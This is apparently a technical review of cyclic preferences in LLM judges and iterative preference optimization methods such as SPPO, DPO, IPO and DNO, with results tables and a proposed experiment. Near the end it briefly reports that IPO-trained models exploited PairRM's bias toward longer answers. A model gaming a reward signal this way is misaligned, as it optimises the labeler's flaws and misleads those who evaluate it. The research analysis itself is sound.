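A cycle among three single verdicts is much weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than a cycle among three estimated probabilities. As shown earlier, a labeler who ranks three answers consistently but gets each comparison right only 60% of the time produces a cycle in 24% of triples. Taking the majority of 25 independent labels per pair lowers this to 13%, and 101 labels lower it to about 2%.

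Xu and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared 20 models by their average win rates. When they used both presentation orders, with two calls per order, no three models formed a cycle. When they kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Repeating a comparison doesn't remove systematic error, so a judge that misreads the same answer on every call can still show a cycle in its estimated probabilities.

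### Removing cycles from a judge

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat non-transitive comparisons as low-quality data to remove before training a judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compare answers from 14 models in both orders. For each question they drew a tournament graph, with an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner, or arrows both ways if the two orders disagreed. They found every group of answers in which a path of arrows leads from any answer to any other. Within each group they ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped the comparisons that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

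Researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on the full data and another on the filtered data, then tested both on answers from seven other models.

| Measure | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-transitivity | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Structural entropy (lower means a clearer ranking) | 0.8113 | 0.7234 |
| Agreement with people | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.96 | 0.97 |

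Qwen2.5-Max scored 67.96% on non-transitivity. Removing a random 20% of the data gave results close to using all of it, so the improvement came from which comparisons the filter removed.

These percentages measure the share of answers that belong to a group in which any answer can be reached from any other by following arrows, so they aren't directly comparable to the lower rates that Xu and colleagues found. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and worst answers flips with the order in which they are shown. That flip adds an arrow from the best answer to the worst, which links all seven, so the measure gives 100% even though no strict cycle exists.

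The small gain in human agreement shows that dropping the comparisons did no visible harm. With about 650 test questions, a 67% agreement rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, although the comparison between judges is more precise because both were tested on the same questions. The human data contain only two answers per question, so they can't show whether people's own preferences cycle. Ranking by number of wins is close to a scalar fit under uniform sampling, so ELSPR applies the scalar repair to the judge's training data, before policy training begins.

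In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the inconsistency to coarse verdicts and ambiguous ties. A verdict of win, loss or tie doesn't show how close the call was. Their method instead uses the judge's probabilities with the two responses presented in both orders. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, it reduced transitivity violations from 15.22% to 4.40% without retraining, so about 70% of the violations depended on how they read the judge's output.

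### Cycles that real preferences produce

A judge can also cycle while applying a sensible rule without error. Yu and colleagues describe three answers that differ in rigor, vividness and richness:

| | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | middle | worst |
| Answer B | middle | worst | best |
| Answer C | worst | best | middle |

If the judge prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A majority vote among three annotators with different rankings can produce the same cycle. Repeating the comparisons or reordering the answers would not remove it. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, the HelpSteer cycles arose because the criterion changed from pair to pair.

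Whether to keep such a cycle depends on what the three rankings represent. Counting how many criteria favor each response ignores how large the differences are. A judge that adds up weighted scores never cycles, so a developer who thinks the criteria trade off at fixed rates can regard the cycle as a flaw in the counting rule. That argument is harder to make when the rankings belong to three people, because it requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

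In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a probabilistic model of individual preferences, the chance that majority preferences contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that no reward model can fully capture cyclic preferences.

If three people each rank the answers at random, any three answers form a majority cycle with probability 1/18. Triples with no answers in common are independent, so the chance that $K$ answers contain no cycle is at most $(17/18)^{K/3}$ when $K$ is a multiple of three. For 300 answers, that is about 0.3%. The same argument works for the Luce model, in which better answers are more likely to rank high, provided the answers' strengths stay within a fixed range.

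The theorem is about whether cycles exist, and they can be very weak. If 1,000 people rank answers at random, a typical majority is about 1.6 percentage points from an even split. Under the earlier stability formula, exact DPO with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$ remains stable under a symmetric cycle of up to 4.3 points. This tolerance disappears if the loop always records the majority's favorite as the winner.

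Some of these cycles are also sampling noise. If everyone draws a ranking from the same Luce model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another has exactly the BT form, so a reward model can represent it exactly. The majorities of a small panel can still cycle, but these cycles disappear as the panel grows, unless answers tie. Cycles that persist in large panels require people whose preferences differ systematically.

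### Several criteria and the best answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, separate two sources of intransitivity: inconsistent judgments on a single criterion, and the merging of several criteria into one verdict. They tested both with Qwen3-14B as the judge, on 100 prompts, each with a checklist. In one setup the judge gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, and in the other it compared the answers on each item separately. They ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged five calls.

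Splitting the checklist reduced cycles but did not eliminate them, so merging criteria is only part of the cause. Both versions often produced cycles when prompts had many answers. This is compatible with the low rates in Xu and colleagues' table, because eight answers contain 56 triples. If 2.86% of triples cycle, such a prompt has 1.6 cyclic triples on average.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the prompts with no Condorcet winner, that is, no answer that beats all the others. Splitting the checklist reduced this number too. For training, whether a Condorcet winner exists matters more than whether a cycle exists, because the loop can still converge if every answer in the cycle loses to the winner. Even if a large population ranked eight answers at random, there would be a Condorcet winner by majority vote about 58% of the time. A missing Condorcet winner doesn't prove that the best answers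 cycle, however, because two answers may tie for first.

Their training method keeps the criteria apart. Write $P^k(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the win rate on criterion $k$. For one prompt, the target is the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_k\,\min_{\pi'}\,\big[P^k(\pi\succ\pi') + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\big].$$

The policy therefore has to do well on its worst criterion, against rivals that stay near the reference. It can no longer guarantee winning half its comparisons. Suppose answer A always wins on accuracy and answer B always wins on brevity. Without the penalty, the best policy writes each answer half the time, but it wins only 25% of accuracy comparisons against A and 25% of brevity comparisons against B.

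If merging the criteria only removed noise, training on them separately should bring no benefit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on separate criteria scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 44.2 for the version trained on a joint verdict. On AlpacaEval the two versions scored 55.4 and 55.3. With a correction for answer length, the joint version scored 38.2 and the separate version 37.6. The results suggest that a joint verdict sometimes loses useful information, but they don't show that the lost information was cyclic.

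### Several orderings inside one judge

A single language model may behave like a group of people with different rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare items within four sets of 50. The sets were jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people in the Moral Machine, a series of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each set, using four prompt wordings and both orders.

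They tested for strong transitivity, the condition in Chen and colleagues' collapse theorem. Every model violated it on every set by more than the estimated sampling noise, even within a single wording and order, so fixed effects of wording or position can't explain the result. The noise estimate assumes that preferences depend on the gap between two items' average win rates, an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close.

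Such violations don't have to be cycles. The earlier example of consistent preferences among A, B and C violates strong transitivity too.

Chawla and colleagues then modeled each judge as a mixture of orderings. On each comparison, the judge picks ordering $k$ with probability $w_k$, then either guesses, with probability $\epsilon_k$, or follows a BT model with that ordering's scores:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\Big[\tfrac{\epsilon_k}{2} + (1-\epsilon_k)\,\sigma\big(r^{(k)}_i - r^{(k)}_j\big)\Big].$$

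To check whether the extra parameters were fitting noise, they hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B's choices required one ordering, DeepSeek-R1 14B's nearly five, and human choices on the same dilemmas between two and three. The largest component of the human mixture favors protecting children and pregnant women, while another favors protecting people of high status.

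If a judge's orderings reflect values that different users hold, removing the cycle they produce loses information. But the orderings may instead reflect errors, which can be as stable and as well organized as preferences. In the factual sets, four of the seven models needed more than one ordering even for city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

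A mixture of orderings also can't explain every cycle. Each BT component is equivalent to a random ranking, so the two-thirds limit on pooled annotators applies here too, and no number of internal orderings can produce the 80% cycle.

### Testing whether a cycle persists

A developer can test a judge by having it compare every pair of the current policy's answers in both orders. A triple passes if its three preferences form a cycle and each stays the same in both orders. If the judge flipped a coin on every call, one triple in 32 would pass on average, or nearly two for a prompt with eight answers. If the developer repeats all the comparisons with a second wording and requires the same cycle again, the rate falls to one triple in 2,048.

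Of Xu and colleagues' 805 instructions, 217 were consistent, and only one of those was non-transitive. Only that one would pass the first stage, which suggests that most of the cycles measured for GPT-4-Turbo, a judge from 2023, were close calls or errors.

A real cycle can fail the test. In the strongest cycle that a mixture of rankings can produce, each link has a win rate of two thirds, or log-odds of 0.69. A position bias larger than 0.69 reverses the preference in one of the two orders, so the triple fails. The developer should therefore also record whether the probabilities averaged over both orders form a cycle, since averaging preserves the direction of a preference under the simple bias described above.

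Passing doesn't prove that a cycle is a preference either, because a judge can repeat the same mistake in both orders. Questions with known answers, such as city populations, can serve as a control because every cycle there is an error. If triples of open-ended answers pass no more often than triples of cities, the test gives no reason to treat the judge's cycles as preferences. For triples that do pass, the developer can ask the judge about each criterion separately. If the judge ranks the answers consistently on every criterion, the cycle came from combining the criteria.

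Only people can confirm that a cycle reflects what people want. Several annotators would have to compare all three pairs of answers in the cycle. With 100 labels per pair, a two-thirds majority is more than three standard errors from an even split, so confirming one such cycle takes about 300 labels. Because each cycle needs so many labels, it makes sense to start with cycles among answers that the policy often produces and that no answer outside the cycle clearly beats.

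## What trained models show about the two labelers

A cycle in the judge's preferences can affect training only if it reaches the loss, and many published pipelines remove it before then. They turn the judge's output into one score per answer, then pair high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. All the pairs for a prompt therefore follow a single ranking and cannot form a cycle, even when the judge's verdicts do.

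### How verdicts become training pairs

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) labeled answers with PairRM, whose pairwise log-odds need not be transitive. For each prompt, they sampled five answers, averaged each answer's log-odds against all five, and trained on the answers with the highest and lowest averages.

Suppose the judge has the 80% cycle, and the five samples are three paraphrases of answer 1, one copy of answer 2 and one of answer 3. The averages are 0 for answer 1, −0.55 for answer 2 and +0.55 for answer 3. The pipeline therefore records answer 3 as the winner over answer 2, although the judge picks answer 2 in 80% of direct comparisons between them. If the next policy mostly writes answer 3, the same calculation makes answer 2 the winner over answer 1. The scores are consistent within each batch but change from round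 to round, as they would if the developer kept refitting a reward model.

DNO-Prct, the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, scores each answer instead of comparing answers in pairs. In the re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o saw five answers from the model being trained and one of its own, and rated each from 0 to 6. Answers rated at least 5 became winners and were paired with losers rated at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the winner came from the model being trained and the loser from GPT-4o.

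Ratings of answers shown side by side are still transitive, but each rating may depend on the other answers shown. GPT-4o's own answers, written before training began, had an average rating of 4.86 in the first round of the Llama run and 4.26 in the third. Each round used different prompts, so Tsai and colleagues can't tell whether the average fell because the prompts were harder or because GPT-4o's answers looked worse next to a better model's.

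The knockout tournament in the INPO experiments uses direct verdicts, but it also produces just one pair per prompt. If the judge's three favorite answers form a cycle, the winner depends on the draw. For example, if the judge prefers answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, then 3 wins when 1 and 2 meet first, and 1 wins when 2 and 3 meet first.

Raw pairwise labels, as used in the loop of Guo and colleagues, record the judge's preference between two answers sampled from the policy. But a cycle needs three comparisons on the same prompt, so a loop that labels one pair per prompt and never returns to that prompt cannot put a full cycle into the training data.

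### The same judge with different losses

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, fits the winner and the loser separately. For each of them it minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\hat P(y\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big]\right)^2,$$

where $\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the answer's average win probability against the five samples. An answer that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less than half the time should become less likely. DPO and IPO control only the gap between the two, so they can lower the probability of both answers as long as the loser's falls further.

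Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds with each loss, using the same labeler and pair-selection method. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The table gives win rates corrected for length, on which the starting model scored 17.1%.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
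|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

SPPO is the only one of the three that improves every round. But Snorkel, a publicly released model, scored 26.4% after another team trained it with three rounds of DPO from the same starting point and with the same labeler. The two versions of iterative DPO differ by about 4 points, while SPPO leads Snorkel, the better of the two, by about 2. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, SPPO and Snorkel were nearly level at 7.59 and 7.58.

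SPPO also had more information than the DPO and IPO runs, because it learned how often each answer won and they learned only which one won. To test how much the estimate of that rate mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced the average over five answers with an estimate based only on the chosen winner and loser. SPPO then scored 28.3% after three rounds, almost the same as before.

This result also bears on cycles. In the batch with three paraphrases of answer 1, answer 3 wins 62% of the time against the five samples, so SPPO raises its probability. With only the direct comparison to answer 2, answer 3's estimated win rate is 35%, so SPPO lowers its probability. If many batches looked like this, the two versions should have trained noticeably different models. Their length-corrected scores were nearly equal, although the five-answer version wrote longer answers and led by 2.8 points without the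 correction. This evidence is indirect and comes from single runs, but it suggests that strong cycles rarely determined the updates.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often gave one answer a large advantage even when a separate text-embedding model rated the two as nearly identical in meaning. Their correction multiplies the win rate's distance from one half by one minus the answers' similarity. If three answers formed a cycle in which each beat the next 80% of the time, and every pair had a similarity of 0.9, the correction would reduce those win rates to 53%.

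The correction, combined with a second change that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, raised Llama-3-8B's third-round score from 38.8% to 41.0%. In a separate test with a different judge setup, plain SPPO scored 44.8%, compared with 46.2% with the label correction alone and 47.5% with both changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also report that plain SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0% after the first round to 29.8% after the third, while its AlpacaEval score rose. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the standard error of each score is about 2 points and the drop could be chance. Their table also lists iterative DPO and IPO, but the figures are identical to those of Wu and colleagues, so they don't represent a second run of either method.

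INPO and COMAL also change the update, so their results are evidence about whole training loops rather than labelers. Tsai and colleagues cite a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 42.6% for INPO, which started from a Llama-3-8B model and used an open-weight pairwise labeler. The difference between that score and SPPO's 38.8% can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the starting model, labeler and prompts also differ.

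### The same loss with different preference models

Huang and colleagues came closer to comparing the two kinds of labeler. They trained a BT reward model, a GPM and an HRC model on the same 80,000 comparisons, building the preference models once on Gemma-2B and once on Llama-3.1-8B. They then froze all three and used each one's win probabilities for three rounds of SPPO on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

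The table shows the results after the third round. AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected, and each cell lists the result for the Gemma-based labeler first, then the result for the Llama-based one.

| Labeler and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| BT with SPPO | 40.1% / 40.6% | 40.9% / 43.7% | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| GPM with SPPO | 40.3% / 41.1% | 42.1% / 41.2% | 7.70 / 7.55 |
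| HRC with SPPO | 43.0% / 40.6% | 43.6% / 44.6% | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC with DSPPO | 44.8% / 41.9% | 46.8% / 44.7% | 8.24 / 7.86 |

The first two methods differ only in whether the labeler can represent a cycle. GPM leads by less than a point on AlpacaEval, scores higher in one Arena-Hard comparison and lower in the other, and scores lower on MT-Bench both times. When Huang and colleagues rescored the Llama-based runs with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, GPM kept its AlpacaEval lead, by 0.5 and 1.8 points. The rescoring tests whether the lead depends on the evaluator, but not whether it would hold if the models were trained again, because each configuration appears as one run. Huang and colleagues also found that models trained with GPM gave longer answers, as Zhang and colleagues had found in their own alignment experiments with GPM.

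HRC's lead over BT is 2.9 points with the Gemma-based labeler and almost zero with the Llama-based one. Its accuracy advantage on RewardBench 2 is also larger with Gemma. More accurate labels on ordinary pairs could therefore explain the better policy, even if cycles contribute nothing.

The best result, 44.75% on AlpacaEval, comes from Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which changes the labeler from round to round. HRC's log-odds are the sum of a transitive part $s_T$ and a cyclic part $s_C$. In round $t$, DSPPO uses

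$$s_t = s_T + s_C + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\,(s_T - s_C).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a parameter of the schedule, not the on-policy share. Huang and colleagues set it to 1, which gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round, so the labeler that produced their best model started as a purely scalar reward.

They tried other values of $\lambda$ with the Llama-based HRC model. In round $t$, the cyclic part has weight $1-\lambda/\sqrt t$, which the table lists, and the transitive part has weight $1+\lambda/\sqrt t$.

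| λ | Cyclic weight, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.41 | −0.15 | 40.2% |

Huang and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum, in which the model first learns the overall ranking and then the finer cyclic preferences. Another, simpler explanation that fits the results is that the cyclic part has little effect on AlpacaEval scores. At $\lambda = 2$ the sign of the cyclic part is reversed in all three rounds, so the labeler uses the opposite of the cyclic preferences it learned, yet the score is only half a point below that of the unscheduled version. Doubling the cyclic part at the expense of the ranking lowers the score by more.

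Neither interpretation is certain. A larger transitive weight also makes the labeler more confident, which could help by itself, and HRC's cyclic part may encode some of the ranking. Running SPPO with a BT reward scaled up by the same schedule would help separate these effects.

Ye and colleagues' online experiment doesn't isolate the labeler's effect either. Their online version of IPO won 78% of comparisons against offline IPO, while offline DPO won 41%. The large gain could come from training on fresh answers, which also helped Guo and colleagues. Ye and colleagues did not run online DPO with a BT reward, which would be needed to test the labeler.

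### An independent test of DNO-Prct

Tsai and colleagues trained two models with DNO-Prct for three rounds and measured their length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 6.8% to 18.4%. Ordinary offline DPO, with three passes over a fixed dataset, raised the win rates to 37.0% and 7.1%. When a larger open-weight model from the trained model's family replaced GPT-4o as the rater, Llama achieved 62% of its original gain and Mistral 82%.

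Much of the gain depends on GPT-4o's answers. In a separate set of Llama runs, the full method scored 43.9%, but only 37.0% when Tsai and colleagues left GPT-4o's answers out of the candidates. Always treating GPT-4o's answer as the winner gave 35.2%, probably because this penalizes the model's own answers even when they are better. Keeping only the pairs that GPT-4o's answer won gave 38.0%.

The method also replays some training pairs from earlier rounds. A Llama model first trained on example answers reached 35.0% without replay and 44.9% with it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that without the old pairs, a model returns to behavior that earlier rounds had penalized. That return could look like the rotation in the theory. But they measured only overall scores, and forgetting would cause the same decline even with a perfectly transitive labeler.

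Other choices mattered less. Varying the number of sampled answers from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum rating gap from one to five changed it by at most 2.4. The score varied more between implementations. With the same nominal rating gap of two points, the full method scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the ablation runs and 37.7% in a third pipeline that capped the number of training steps. Most differences between labelers in Huang and colleagues' experiments are smaller than this 7.6-point range.

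Tsai and colleagues list several gaps between the practical method and the theory. DNO's target probability for a pair is $\sigma$ of a difference in win rates, so it can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. The practical version trains as though the target were 1. The theory allows this if the developer rescales the rewards and $\beta$ and keeps only pairs with a large reward gap, but a two-point gap on a rating scale may not be a large gap in win rate. The answers also become out of date within a round, because the model writes them all before training begins. The theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the rounds' policies, which nobody tested.

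GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent in the main test and judged the results, so some of the measured gain may come from resembling GPT-4o. Answers also grew longer, from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from about 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral. Each configuration was run once, in 2024. Tsai and colleagues say that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences. Their own online DPO run, the closest in the study to raw pairwise labeling, scored 29.9%, below the starting model, but they had tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion from it.

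### Why these runs could not reveal cycling

Wu, Huang, Tsai and their colleagues all stopped after three rounds. The fastest orbit in the exact three-answer map takes three rounds to repeat, so their runs were too short to show a second cycle, and slower rotations would have barely begun. Wu and colleagues used a coefficient equivalent to $\beta = 0.001$. If the update that SPPO approximates were applied exactly at that value to the 80% cycle, starting from 36%, 32% and 32%, the model would produce answer 3 after round 1, answer 2 after rounds 2 and 3, answer 1 after rounds 4 to 6, and answer 3 again only after round 7. Real training takes far smaller steps than the exact update, so any rotation would probably be even slower.

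Wu and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both split their prompts into three parts and used one part per round, which is another obstacle to rotation. The theory describes a loop that keeps relabeling answers to the same prompt. If new answers to each prompt are generated only once, a rotation can continue only if it carries over to other prompts. That might happen with a general style, such as a shift from brief answers to thorough ones to cautious ones and back, but it is less likely with a cycle among three particular answers.

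A win rate against one fixed opponent could fail to show even a full rotation. Suppose the policy writes answer 3, then 2, then 1, while the opponent writes all three equally often. The policy wins half its comparisons every round, so the plot is flat. If the opponent always writes answer 1, the policy wins 80%, then 20%, then 50%, which looks like early progress followed by over-optimization and a partial recovery.

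Averaging over prompts makes cycles even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues found strict cycles on 23 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions when they compared closely matched models. Even if a policy's win rate on all 23 swung together between 20% and 80%, its overall score would change by only 1.7 points. That is comparable to the standard error of a raw AlpacaEval win rate, which Tsai and colleagues put at up to 1.9 points.

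The measured direction of change can also depend on the opponent. In Tsai and colleagues' Mistral run, the third round raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 13.6% to 18.4%, while the win rate against an older GPT-4 fell from 38.7% to 38.2%. The drop is too small to interpret, but anyone using only one of the two opponents would have described the round differently.

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to compare the starting model and the DPO, IPO and SPPO models from every round with one another, rather than only with a fixed opponent. Within each method, newer models beat older ones, so the overall win rates show no sign of cycling in three rounds. These comparisons also help explain IPO's decline in the first table. Its later models did better under PairRM but worse under GPT-4 Turbo, and their answers were much longer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting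 PairRM's bias toward longer answers, which is over-optimization of a frozen labeler rather than a cycle.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a frozen scalar reward with raw pairwise verdicts over enough rounds to see a rotation. A direct test would start every run from the same model and use the same prompts in every round, with the same loss, $\beta$, reference and number of sampled answers. Only the labels would differ:

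- In one run, a BT reward model labels every round. The developer trains it beforehand on the judge's comparisons of the starting model's answers, then freezes it.
- In another, the judge labels each sampled pair directly, in both orders, with no conversion to scores.
- A third run refits the BT reward model each round on the judge's new comparisons.

Training the reward models on the same judge's verdicts matters because otherwise the runs might differ only because one labeler is more accurate. The run with refitting would show whether stability comes from using a scalar score or from freezing it. In the exact theory, the refitted run follows the same path as the judge-labeled run, so if both rotate while the run with a frozen reward model settles, freezing stops the rotation.

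The developer would sample each label from the judge's estimated probabilities, because always recording the more likely winner exaggerates slight intransitivity. The developer would need to sample the reward models' labels the same way.

Twenty rounds would cover about two cycles of a ten-round rotation. Researchers would then compare every checkpoint with every other, including those from the other runs. Under steady improvement, a model beats all its predecessors, usually by a larger margin for older ones. In a rotation, it loses to some of them, as in the earlier six-round example. Researchers need to keep the results separate for each prompt, because different prompts can be at different points in a cycle. They should also check a suspected rotation against the judge's verdicts on individual answers, because of cases like Munos and colleagues' number example.

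Researchers could use the same matches to test the guarantee for SPPO's average policy, without running more matches or deploying twenty models at once. This works because a uniform mixture of the checkpoints from one run has a win rate against any opponent equal to the average of those checkpoints' win rates. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends INPO to several opponents, gives a similar guarantee for the distribution of play over all rounds, so the test could be adapted to its method too.

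A control run would show whether the setup can detect rotation, using a judge with a known preference cycle and prompts where the model often writes all three answers in the cycle. The judge could, for example, prefer whichever answer wins on two of three criteria. If the model does not rotate in that run, finding no rotation with an ordinary judge is weak evidence about that judge's preferences, because the small training steps may prevent rotation. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

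The three main runs would give 61 models, counting the shared starting model once, and 1,830 pairs. Comparing each pair on 200 test prompts in both answer orders would take 732,000 comparisons, about six times the number of GPT-4o calls in one of Tsai and colleagues' three-round runs. A small open-weight judge such as PairRM could handle most of them, and a second judge could recheck a sample to distinguish a rotation from over-optimization.
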